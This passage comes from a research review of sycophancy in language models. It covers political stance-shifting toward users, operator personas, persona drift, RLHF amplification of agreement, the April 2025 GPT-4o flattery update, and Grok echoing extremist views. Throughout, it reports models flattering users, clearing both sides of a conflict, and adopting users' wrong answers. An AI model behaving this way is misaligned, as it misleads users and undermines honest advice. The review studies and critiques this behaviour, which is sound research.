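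When a test uses only posts whose writers the forum condemned, every disagreement with the forum counts as siding with the user, and a model that answered at random would score 50 percent, about the same as the actual average. Scores ranged from 18 percent for Gemini to 79 percent for Qwen, so random answering doesn't describe the models well. But a high score could also mean that a model applies different standards from the forum's voters. One user asked whether it was wrong to leave rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the user's intention to clean up and blamed the park. That may be flattery, or it may be a different opinion about who is responsible for the rubbish. Li and colleagues object to human baselines for this reason. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum may reflect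 the norms of a particular population, though they found similar results with judgements from paid online workers.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by giving models both sides of a conflict. It uses 1,591 forum posts whose writers the forum had judged not to be at fault, and GPT-4o rewrote each post from the other person's point of view. In one post, a daughter refuses to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". In the rewritten version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. Gemini sided with the daughter both times, while GPT-4o told each of them that she was not at fault.

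On average, the models cleared both sides in 48 percent of pairs, compared with the 25 percent expected from coin flips. Different moral standards can't easily explain this, since any consistent standard would usually favour one side. Two other explanations need to be ruled out. A rewritten story may omit or soften what the wrongdoer did, so that both answers are reasonable given what each user reported. A model that is lenient with everyone would also clear both sides without favouring the user. Li and colleagues' results count against general leniency, because their models blamed the unnamed narrator in 58 to 94 percent of posts. Running both tests on the same models and posts would give stronger evidence.

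### Words already in the prompt

Language models tend to reproduce text they have just received, regardless of who wrote it, which is called contextual entrainment. This complicates all these comparisons, because they assume that something about the user changes the answer. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) measured this tendency for whole sentences in 26 models. If "Paris is part of France" precedes a question about which country Tokyo is in, the model gives the Paris sentence a much higher probability as a reply than it would without that context. The same happened with false statements, and with opinions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes, when the opinion in the prompt answered a different question. For example, a sentence about preferring neighbours who share one's language might precede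 a question about the importance of family.

The effect shrank as models grew, though in larger models the context had more influence on the probability of other sentences. Liu and Chu traced the copying to 2 to 4 percent of attention heads, the components a model uses to draw on earlier text. Turning these heads off reduced the copying without harming the model's performance.

They measured the probability that a model repeats a sentence word for word, which isn't the same as agreeing with it. A sentence can also become many times more probable and still be too unlikely to appear. So the experiment doesn't show how much of a typical stance shift comes from repetition, though it does show which study designs are vulnerable to the problem. Atwell and colleagues changed only a name to "I", and Li and colleagues used the same post in both conditions, so repetition should affect both sides of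 their comparisons about equally. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the prompts with an opinion contained several emphatic sentences that the baseline prompts lacked. Attributing those sentences to someone the user disagrees with would help separate the effect of the words from the effect of the user's endorsement.

### One name for many behaviours

Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Nogueira and colleagues count any mirroring, however good the user's arguments were. Atwell and colleagues count movement beyond what the evidence justifies, and Li and colleagues count a gap between a model's independent judgement and its reply to the user. *ELEPHANT* builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image people try to maintain in company. It defines sycophancy as preserving the user's face too much, so reassurance and vague advice can count. The models validated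 users' feelings in 72 percent of replies to advice questions, compared with 22 percent for humans. Li and colleagues would treat much of that validation as tone rather than sycophancy.

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, argue that "sycophancy" now covers behaviours too different for researchers to compare or combine their results. They reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through framing, omission or tone. Forty-four papers covered open agreement on questions with checkable answers, and 30 covered open agreement on matters of opinion, including some that covered both. Only one covered subtle deference to the user's supposed abilities.

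A model's sycophancy ranking can depend on the test. SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether models give way when users dispute a fact, ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while *ELEPHANT* ranks Gemini as the least. OpenAI reported changes to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, yet the model still scored high on *ELEPHANT*. Both can be true, because a model may resist false statements and still reassure people who have behaved badly. Ye and colleagues also cite evidence that models represent agreement and praise separately, and that researchers can strengthen or weaken each independently.

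Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts. Although 94.3 percent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, they disagreed about which behaviours count as sycophantic. Most included favouring the user's position, even through selective framing. When the behaviour concerned the user as a person, the experts reliably recognised only open flattery and unwarranted praise as sycophancy, and were divided over softening feedback and avoiding criticism.

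Most of the experiments on political views fall into Ye and colleagues' category of open agreement on matters of opinion, so they are more comparable with one another than with tests of factual errors or flattery. But pooling results within that category can still mislead. For example, averaging Fu and colleagues' results for political labels with those for opinions would make models with opposite weaknesses look alike.

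## What operator instructions and assigned personas change

An operator can set the position a model starts from (*b* in the log-odds equation), for example by telling it to write as a free-market economist. The operator can also change how far users move the model from that position (*w*, the weight on the user), by telling it to match or ignore each reader's outlook. There is strong evidence that a system prompt can change *b*. Its effect on *w* seems to depend on whether it includes instructions about the user, and most assigned personas include none.

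### Setting the starting position

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial models on a political questionnaire of 70 statements, with and without an assigned persona. The twelve personas covered four directions (economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian) at three strengths each. Each persona was a description of up to 250 words that addressed the model as "you" and replaced the default system prompt. The models had to choose one of five labels for each statement, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and took the questionnaire ten times in each condition.

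The persona accounted for 88 percent of the variance on the economic axis and 93 percent on the social axis, while the choice of model accounted for 2.5 and 0.7 percent. Bućan and colleagues concede that the persona's share is large partly because they wrote the personas to cover the whole political range. They put more weight on the model's small share, arguing that a model with rigid safeguards would have made that share larger.

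Similar average scores across models are weak evidence that the models follow personas equally. A model whose answers stayed near its baseline under every persona might have much the same average as the others, because their left-wing and right-wing answers would average out to somewhere near the middle. The difference would show up mainly in the interaction between persona and model, which came to 8.4 percent on the economic axis and 5.1 percent on the social one. On axes that run from 0 to 100, Kimi K2 moved an average of 33 points from its baseline, compared with 24 for DeepSeek-Chat v3.1.

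Personas also made the models take sides more often. Without a persona, the models chose the neutral label 38 percent of the time overall, and Qwen3.6 Max chose it more than 80 percent of the time. With the most radical economic-left persona, the overall figure fell to 2 percent. The questionnaire format probably contributed to this, since the models had to answer with a single label and couldn't hedge. But when Bućan and colleagues gave DeepSeek explicit permission to refuse, it still refused only about 1 percent of the items.

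The models moved further right than left, similar to how conservative users shift answers more than progressive users do. The table shows the average movement under the strongest version of each persona and how far the answers ended up from the extreme that persona represents.

| Persona | Distance moved | Distance left to the extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.8 | 7.9 |
| Economic right | 52.0 | 11.5 |
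| Socially libertarian | 25.5 | 27.3 |
| Socially authoritarian | 49.3 | 17.1 |

Bućan and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' starting positions. Six of the seven models began on the economic left and all seven on the progressive side, so they had further to move under right-wing and authoritarian personas. This explanation fits the economic axis well, where the models moved less under the left-wing persona than under the right-wing one but ended closer to the extreme.

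The models' starting point explains the results less well for authority. On a scale from authority (0) to liberty (100), their average baseline was about 56. The authoritarian persona moved them 50 of the 56 points available in that direction, and the libertarian persona moved them 29 of the 44 available in the other. The starting point can't account for all of that difference. The authoritarian persona may have been more forcefully written or easier for the models to imitate.

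An operator may also get positions it didn't ask for. In a follow-up, personas specified views on economics and government but not on social questions such as tradition. The models' scores on the social axis still varied by 32 to 62 points, depending on the model. The persona that combined free markets with strong authority moved every model to the traditional side. When other personas asked for unusual combinations, such as left-wing economics with traditional values, the models matched them less closely than they matched familiar ones. The questionnaire could explain some of this, because one statement can count towards more than one axis.

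More extreme instructions didn't always produce more extreme answers. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers with the most radical left-wing persona than with the one a step milder. Bućan and colleagues suggest that safeguards or a limit learned in training may be responsible, but acknowledge that their data can't identify the cause. Their experiment never included a user with opinions, so it measures only an operator's control over the model's starting position.

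### How far users can move a persona

Fu and colleagues did include such users. They assigned five of their thirteen models one of three personas from the Pew typology: the Outsider Left, the centrist Stressed Sideliners, or Faith and Flag Conservatives. Users could be labeled as members of one of these groups, state an opinion, do both or do neither. They tested whether a persona would help a model resist a user whose politics opposed the persona's.

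The table shows the percentage of variance in the comments' positions that each factor accounts for. The last two rows are interactions, which measure how much the effect of the user's label or opinion depends on the persona.

| Factor | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B | Mistral Small 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned persona | 24.9 | 11.2 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 11.2 |
| User's label | 6.4 | 14.5 | 4.2 | 13.1 | 12.3 |
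| User's opinion | 5.7 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Persona and label | 0.7 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Persona and opinion | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

These shares are much smaller than the 88 and 93 percent in the questionnaire experiment, largely because the news items varied so much. The persona was the strongest of the three main factors for DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. The user's label was stronger than the persona for o4-mini and slightly stronger for Mistral.

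The user's label was in the system prompt along with the persona, so the first two rows don't compare the operator with the user. The opinion represents the user better because it came in the user's own message. In all five models, the persona's share was larger than the opinion's, by 1.6 to 4.6 times. This comparison is still uneven, because the persona was an instruction about who to be, while the user only expressed a view. A user who demanded that the model answer as a conservative would have been a closer match for the operator.

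The persona had almost no effect on how far users shifted the models' answers. Fu and colleagues measured each shift against the same model's answer in the same setting without a user signal. Role-play accounted for 0.1 to 1.3 percent of the variance in the size of these shifts. If an operator tells Llama to be a Faith and Flag Conservative, its comments move to the right, but a user with a left-wing opinion can still move them left about as far as without the persona. In the notation above, the persona changed *b* and left *w* roughly the same.

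It is not entirely clear what this number compares. The factor is called "role-play" in the text, which suggests a comparison between having a persona and having none, but "system persona" in a figure caption, which suggests a comparison among the three. In the first case, one persona could have increased users' influence and another reduced it without affecting the average.

The interactions in the table show whether users moved some personas more than others. For opinions, the largest interaction is less than a tenth of the opinion's own share, so users' arguments moved all three personas by similar amounts. For labels, the interaction is more than a quarter of the label's own share in o4-mini and nearly half in Llama. Fu and colleagues describe persona and user signals as largely additive, which is fair for opinions but too simple for labels in those two models.

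### The same user in two places

The label was in the system prompt, where a description of the user may have a different effect than in the user's own message. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six 2024 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 50 descriptions, including nine political ones such as "socialist" and "nationalist". Each model wrote about every group for every kind of reader, and the only personal information about the reader was in either the system prompt or the user's message.

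When the system prompt identified the reader as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists maintain a system of inequality and exploitation. When it identified the reader as a nationalist, the model wrote that centrists "lack the courage and conviction" to stand up for the nation. When the readers introduced themselves in their own messages instead, the model gave both nearly the same bland description of centrists as people who take ideas from the left and the right.

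Neumann and colleagues measured this across all the groups with a program that rates how negative a text is. For each group a model described, they took the difference between the most and least negative versions across readers. The average difference was larger with the reader identified in the system prompt for five of the six models, and almost identical in the two placements for GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the widest gap between placements. The program rates tone, which can change without a change in stance, but the descriptions of centrists clearly differ in both.

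However, the experiment changed the wording of the description as well as where it appeared. Users said only "I am a socialist", or gave another such description. In the system prompt, the model was told that it was talking to a socialist and should answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". Any model that followed that instruction would give socialists and nationalists different accounts of centrists, wherever the instruction appeared. Isolating the effect of placement would require using the same words in both places.

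Fu and colleagues came closer to this in their small check on placement, but they don't report whether moving a signal made its effect larger or smaller. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) gives more evidence that wording matters. It compared six common ways of conveying a user's background, such as names and explicit statements, and found that responses from seven models varied enough between these cues to change conclusions about bias. A test that uses one sentence in one position is therefore weak evidence of how much a user's identity matters.

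Neumann and colleagues also noticed that models sometimes took on the reader's identity as their own. One reply began as if the model had the reader's chronic condition. This happened most in the smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. When told in the system prompt that the reader was Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro discussed organ transplants in an imitation of African American speech. It also ranked the four patients in a different order than when a reader mentioned being Black in a message.

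This complicates the comparison in Fu and colleagues' table. If a model sometimes treats the description of the user as its own persona, part of the user's apparent influence comes from this unintended second persona.

### Instructions to follow the user

The sentence about staying true to an identity is a flaw in a test of position, but it also shows how an operator can change *w*. A persona sets what the model should think, while an instruction to personalise lets the user affect what it writes. That instruction may explain why personalisation made most models more lenient in Jain and colleagues' experiment but not in Kelley and Riedl's.

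Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, may be a real-world example of this. In July 2025, it posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler in public replies on X. xAI blamed an update to the bot's instructions, not the underlying language model. The company said the update added lines telling Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering and to keep its replies engaging, and that these lines led it to echo extremist views users had already expressed in the same thread. xAI removed the lines.

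If xAI is right, users supplied the content, and the operator's instructions, which had changed that week, made the bot unusually likely to repeat it. The episode would then show more than the user's influence. But this is the company's account of its own failure, and blaming a few lines of instructions is less awkward than blaming the model's training. A proper test would run the same threads with and without those lines. It would also need a second model, because whether an instruction to match a post's tone produces praise for Hitler depends on what the model's training lets it write.

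Operators can also try to push *w* in the other direction. Dubois and colleagues found that rewriting users' statements as questions reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic. An operator could do this rewriting in software without the user seeing it.

Users can't normally see the system prompt either, and the operator may not know everything that precedes the conversation. The company that trained the model may have added its own instructions, and a reseller may have added more. Neumann and colleagues point out that each company may see only its own contribution. Microsoft's suggested prompt for businesses using OpenAI's models on Azure includes an instruction for the model to treat its rules as confidential. A user who gets a suspiciously agreeable answer is therefore unlikely to find out whether the model was instructed to agree.

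### Whose instructions prevail

AI companies rank instructions by their source. OpenAI's Model Spec of May 2024 gave priority to the company's own messages, then to those of the operator (the developer who builds a product on the model), and then to those of the user. If the operator asks for short answers and the user asks for a long one, the model should give a short one.

Models have to be trained to behave this way, and the training doesn't always succeed. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, studied direct conflicts of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. In one example, the system prompt requires at least ten sentences and the user wants fewer than five. Other conflicts concerned the answer's language, word count and use of particular keywords. The experiment built on earlier research in which models often ignored the system prompt's priority but readily obeyed whichever instruction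 came with social authority, such as a chief executive's over an intern's.

Zeng examined the model's internals to find out why, partly by estimating how much each part of a prompt raises or lowers the score of the first token in the reply. The system prompt's demand contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5 percent of prompts. When both demands were in the user's message and one was described as having the support of most professionals, that demand contributed at least as much as the other in 71 percent of prompts. These figures measure contributions to a single token, not how often the model obeyed, but they fit the earlier finding that labeling text as the system's influences the model less than a phrase such as "over 90% of professionals".

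The conflict did show up in the model's internal values. From those values just before the reply began, a simple classifier could predict with good accuracy which instruction the model would follow. So the system prompt's weak priority probably doesn't come from a failure to detect the conflict. Training may also be able to fix it. According to Zeng, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on artificial conflicts, which made it better at following the intended ranking of instructions. A result from one small model released in 2024 is therefore a poor guide to current commercial models.

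The ranking of instructions is also a poor guide to opinions. If one instruction asks for more than ten sentences and another asks for fewer than five, the model has to disobey one of them. But suppose an operator tells a model to comment as a conservative, and a user remarks that taxes on the rich are too low. The user hasn't given an instruction, and the ranking doesn't require the model to disregard a user's beliefs. The model could write a conservative comment that concedes more to this user than it would to someone else, and still obey the operator completely.

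Ranking operators above users determines whose instructions the model follows, but most of the influence in the experiments on stated views doesn't come from instructions. This may be why a persona can largely set a model's initial views without stopping users from shifting them. To address that influence, an operator would have to say explicitly what the model should do with a user's politics. Timoneda found no such rule in the Model Spec, so an operator who doesn't provide one is relying on habits the model acquired in training.

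### Staying in character

These persona experiments all measured single replies or questionnaire answers. A model may also stop playing its persona over a long conversation. Neumann and colleagues cite research showing that models have particular trouble following a system prompt's constraints in longer dialogues. As a dialogue grows, the system prompt makes up a smaller share of the text.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how models take on and lose characters. They told three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, from reviewer and lawyer to ghost and pirate, and recorded the models' activations, the internal numbers they compute while writing. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average for all the roles from the average for the model's ordinary behaviour. This gave them a direction in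 the space of activations, which they call the Assistant Axis. Replies that score high on it resemble a normal AI assistant's, while low-scoring ones resemble a bard's or a ghost's.

Models often adopt a role only in part. Qwen accepted an instruction to be an economist but, when asked where it came from, still said it was a language model developed at Alibaba. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end of the axis, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. An operator's persona may therefore add to the trained character rather than replace it, leaving the trained habits of dealing with users in place. That would be consistent with Fu and colleagues' finding that users moved the models about as far with a persona as without one, although neither experiment tests the connection.

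Lu and colleagues studied drift by having other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models being tested stayed close to their usual character when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it when a user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. Messages that demanded that a model reflect on its own workings or asked it to describe its experiences had this effect. This is another reason to be cautious about what models say about their own consciousness, since the questions themselves can move a model away from its usual character.

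Conversation length alone did not explain the drift. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just said. If so, returning to a practical question should bring the model most of the way back. The higher figures may overstate the latest message's influence, though, because a message about grief probably comes from a conversation that has been about grief throughout.

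These conversations had no system prompt, so they show models leaving the character they acquired in training, not one that an operator assigned. Also, the axis measures how closely a model resembles an assistant, and a model can still closely resemble one while its stated view on a topic such as rent control changes.

The equation from Bigelow and colleagues gives a rough idea of how a political persona might behave. Suppose the persona sets the log-odds of agreeing with a claim at 4, and each message from an opponent counts as one piece of contrary evidence. With *γ* = 1 and *α* = 0.5, the log-odds after *N* messages are 4 - √*N*.

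| Messages from an opponent | Log-odds of agreement | Probability of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98% |
| 1 | 3 | 95% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 9 | 1 | 73% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 25 | -1 | 27% |

The numbers in this example are invented, and real users run out of new arguments. The weight of the persona and of each user argument stays the same throughout, but the persona counts only once while the user keeps adding arguments to the other side. An operator who wants the persona to hold for longer could repeat it later in the conversation, or start a new conversation before the user's side builds up.

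## How training sets the default view and the user's influence on it

Most assigned personas leave the user's weight, *w*, roughly unchanged, so training, which comes before the system prompt, probably sets it. Differences in training could also explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely mirrored Nogueira and colleagues' debaters while Llama 4 Maverick nearly always did.

Every answer depends on the trained weights, so the question to test is whether particular training steps, especially the use of human ratings, increase the user's influence. If so, the next question is whether handling those steps differently would make the model defer less.

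### How ratings come to favour agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause of sycophancy in the human ratings used to train assistants. They found that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. A reward model that predicts such ratings well will give higher scores to responses that agree with the user.

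Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this preference makes the trained model agree more often. They start with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. If two responses have rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

1/(1 + e^-(*r*₁ - *r*₂))

If raters choose the agreeing response 60 percent of the time, its reward is higher than the other response's by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41.

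The developer then adjusts the language model to earn a high average reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. The ideal solution multiplies the old probability of each response *y* to a prompt *x* by a factor that grows with its reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

*p*_new(*y*|*x*) ∝ *p*_old(*y*|*x*) · e^(*β*·*r*(*x*,*y*))

Here *β* is the strength of optimisation. A higher *β* means a weaker penalty, so training favours high-reward responses more strongly. If every agreeing response gets a reward *d* higher than every disagreeing one, training adds *βd* to the log-odds of agreement.

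Suppose a model initially supports a claim half the time, regardless of who asks, and raters prefer answers that agree with the user 60 percent of the time, whichever side the user takes.

| Strength *β* | Support for the claim, supporter asking | Support for the claim, opponent asking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 3 | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
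| 6 | 92% | 8% | 84 points |

At *β* = 1, the model agrees with users exactly as often as raters preferred agreement. With stronger optimisation, a mild preference for agreement among raters becomes a large difference between the answers given to two users with different views.

The same formula shows how ratings can set the default view as well. Let *c* be the extra reward for supporting the claim regardless of who asks, and *d* the extra reward for taking the user's side. In the log-odds equation from earlier, training then gives

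log-odds of agreeing with the claim = (*b* + *βc*) + (*w* + *βd*)·*u*

When raters prefer answers that defend rent control, training shifts the model's default view toward rent control. Training also gives the user more influence over the model's stated view when raters prefer answers that support the user. The same batch of ratings can have both effects. Shapira and colleagues describe the bias behind sycophancy as a preference for whatever stance the user signals, rather than for one side of a debate. Collecting ratings from both sides therefore wouldn't remove it.

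A strong default still limits the effect. If the model began with log-odds of 4 in favour of the claim, even at *β* = 6 an opponent would only lower its support from 98 to 83 percent.

More optimisation can reduce agreement, because responses of the same kind can get very different rewards. Suppose every agreeing response gets a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections get 0 and the tenth, which is unusually good, gets 3. Corrections then average only 0.3. With *β* = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 1.2. With *β* = 2, it multiplies them by about 0.18, because it now strongly favours the rare excellent correction. A developer therefore can't predict whether training will increase agreement just from knowing that raters prefer it on average.

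### What reward models score highly

Shapira and colleagues tested how often open reward models trained on human comparisons favour agreement with the user. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and says they think it does but aren't sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them all.

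On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average than the corrections. The share was similar for three reward models, the largest of which had about eighteen times as many parameters as the smallest. The corrections scored higher on most prompts, so training with these reward models would often reduce sycophancy.

To see whether the scores predict behaviour, the researchers used a method simpler than full reward training. They drew several responses from a model that had not yet had that training and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, agreement with the user's mistake rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. A version of the same model that had been through full reward training was more sycophantic overall, though the researchers compared only this one pair of fairly small models.

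The scores may partly reflect style. The agreeing responses came from a model told to support the user and not correct them, while the corrections came from a model told to put accuracy first. A reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would score the first group higher even if it didn't reward agreement itself. The researchers acknowledge this and didn't control for length or sentiment.

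It is also hard to say how often ratings would favour agreement on political prompts. When a user gets a fact wrong, a rater has a reason to prefer the response that corrects it. On rent control, a rater who wants to reward accuracy has less to go on, so a preference for agreement could have more influence. But the rater may also have firm political views and reward those instead.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may depend heavily on who rates the answers. If people rate answers to their own prompts, a response that matches the user's belief also matches the rater's, and these two reasons for preferring it add up. They conjecture that this produces more sycophantic models than having strangers rate the answers, but they haven't tested it.

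A developer could in principle remove the bonus. The researchers show that the smallest sufficient change is to subtract a fixed amount (*d* in the simple case above) from the reward for agreeing responses. Earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman found that a penalty of this kind reduced sycophancy when a program picked the best of several responses. The subtraction would return agreement to its level before reward training, not to zero. It applies only to prompts in which the user is wrong, so someone has to identify those prompts. For a question like rent control, the developer would first have to decide how much agreement is too much.

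### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The closest thing to a natural experiment was an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI began releasing on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished releasing the next day. According to the company, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

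OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out within days. In it, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called it "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer explanation that followed on 2 May.

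The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. The company scores a model's responses with several reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

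In the notation above, OpenAI believes it raised *d* by adding a signal that favours agreement. The thumbs data also fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, because the person who rates the response also wrote the prompt. But the episode doesn't test the conjecture, because OpenAI changed several things at once and never reported the effect of the thumbs data alone.

The checks before the launch had much the same weakness as the training. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. If people prefer answers that agree with them, though, asking which version they prefer won't reveal that a model agrees too much. Some expert testers said the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process and went ahead. It later said it would add such tests and treat behaviour problems as grounds for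 blocking a launch.

The episode is good evidence about training. The company changed the model while the product and its users stayed the same, the behaviour changed within days, and the company considered the problem serious enough to restore the old version. A similar user with a similar message would have got a more agreeable answer on 26 April than on 23 April, a difference that can't come from the user.

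But both accounts come from OpenAI, which made the mistake, and it doesn't say in either one how much more often the new version agreed with people, or whether its political answers changed at all. Most of the behaviour OpenAI describes is praise and emotional validation, which can change without any change in how often the model agrees with people on matters of opinion.

OpenAI says that the new system prompt removed much of the negative impact before the old model returned. If so, an operator's instruction reduced the model's deference to users even after training had increased it. Three months later, xAI's instruction to match the tone of a post apparently had the opposite effect on its own model.

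### Where an opinion enters the computation

If training determines how much weight a model gives its user, the effect should be visible in the model's internal computation. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in seven models of roughly 7 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 academic subjects. In the baseline, the model received only the question, while in the test the user first endorsed a wrong answer, with a statement like "I believe the right answer is B".

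On average, the models chose the user's wrong answer 63.7 percent of the time, with a range from 46.6 to 95.1 percent. Random guessing among four options would match that answer 25 percent of the time.

The paper lists three of the seven models, OPT, Falcon and Pythia, without the "Instruct" label that marks a model trained to act as an assistant. If they were plain text predictors, then models without preference training followed the user at least 46.6 percent of the time, and ratings can't be the only source of the user's influence. A text predictor can also repeat an answer it has just read because people who state an answer are often right and because models tend to copy recent text. This is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' formula, in which optimisation multiplies a model's existing tendency to agree with users and so would have no effect on a model that never agreed with them.

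Wang and colleagues then examined Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B more closely. These models process text in a series of layers, each of which passes its results to the next. With a technique called the logit lens, researchers can see which answer a model would give if it stopped at a particular layer. In Llama's first ten layers, neither the correct answer nor the user's had an advantage, whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. Between about layers 16 and 19, the correct answer gained an advantage when the prompt included no opinion, while the user's answer gained one when it did.

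The paper's measurements suggest that when the user had stated an opinion, the model never formed a strong preference for the correct answer. This differs slightly from the paper's description of user opinion overriding what the model knows, as the researchers also point out. The knowledge is still stored in the weights, because the same model does better when it gets the question alone.

To test for causation, the researchers swapped internal values between the two conditions. Putting values from the baseline into a run whose prompt included an opinion reduced Llama's agreement by 36 percent. The reverse swap raised agreement to 47 percent even though the prompt contained no opinion. These results are weak evidence about where in the model the opinion takes effect, because the swap was at layer 32 and Llama 3.1 8B has only 32 layers. By then, the model has nearly finished computing its answer,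 so replacing its values comes close to replacing the answer. Swapping values around layer 19, where the preferences diverged, would have been a better test. The paper is also inconsistent about where Llama's internal values differ most between the two conditions, giving layer 23 in one place and layer 32 in another.

### A professor's opinion and a beginner's

Wang and colleagues also had the user claim to be a beginner, an intermediate student or an expert, such as a professor of computer science. This changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percent in any model.

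A professor's answer to a computer science question is better evidence than a beginner's and warrants more deference. A model that used Bayes' rule would therefore shift further toward the professor's answer. These models shifted about as far for both, so their agreement doesn't seem to come from an estimate of how likely the user was to be right.

Grammatical person affected agreement more than expertise did. Agreement was on average 13.6 percent higher when the expert spoke in the first person than when the prompt attributed the same opinion to a third party ("they believe"). Atwell and colleagues found a difference in the same direction when they replaced a stranger's name with "I".

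The evidence does not establish the explanation offered for the expertise result, that models don't represent expertise internally. The researchers projected Llama's internal values onto a few dimensions and found that the three levels of expertise overlapped, while prompts with an opinion alone formed a separate cluster in almost exactly the opposite direction. But projections like this normally centre the data, so if three of four equal-sized groups lie close together, the fourth will appear opposite them however small the real distance. The model might also represent expertise in dimensions that the projection left out, but not use it when choosing an answer.

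All seven models are small and old by current standards, and the test used only factual questions with one-letter answers. The test shows how trained weights can turn a user's opinion into the model's answer, but not which stage of training produced the effect, because it didn't compare the same model before and after preference training.

### Two releases of Grok

A comparison of two versions of Grok bears more directly on political views. Timoneda ran his abortion conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026, before the main experiment, and ran the same scripts with Grok 4.3 in July. As before, higher scores mean that answers favor wider legality. GPT-5.5 was the only judge for both versions, so the Grok 4.3 figures differ somewhat from those given earlier, which combined two judges' scores.

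| User | Grok 3, positions taken | Grok 3, average position | Grok 4.3, positions taken | Grok 4.3, average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 | 29% | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 | 15% | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0% | none | 7% | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 | 33% | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 | 16% | 0.83 |

Timoneda concludes that Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. Between the two releases, the average answer to strong liberals fell by almost five points, while the average for moderate liberals stayed the same. The evidence that Grok 4.3 still accommodates conservatives comes mainly from its answers to strong conservatives, because the average for moderate conservatives was close to that for undecided users.

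Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 also differed in which users they took a position with. After the user had pressed twice, Grok 3 took a position with 56 percent of strong liberals and 4 percent of strong conservatives. Grok 4.3 did so with 30 percent of strong liberals and 32 percent of strong conservatives, and most often with moderate conservatives, at 62 percent.

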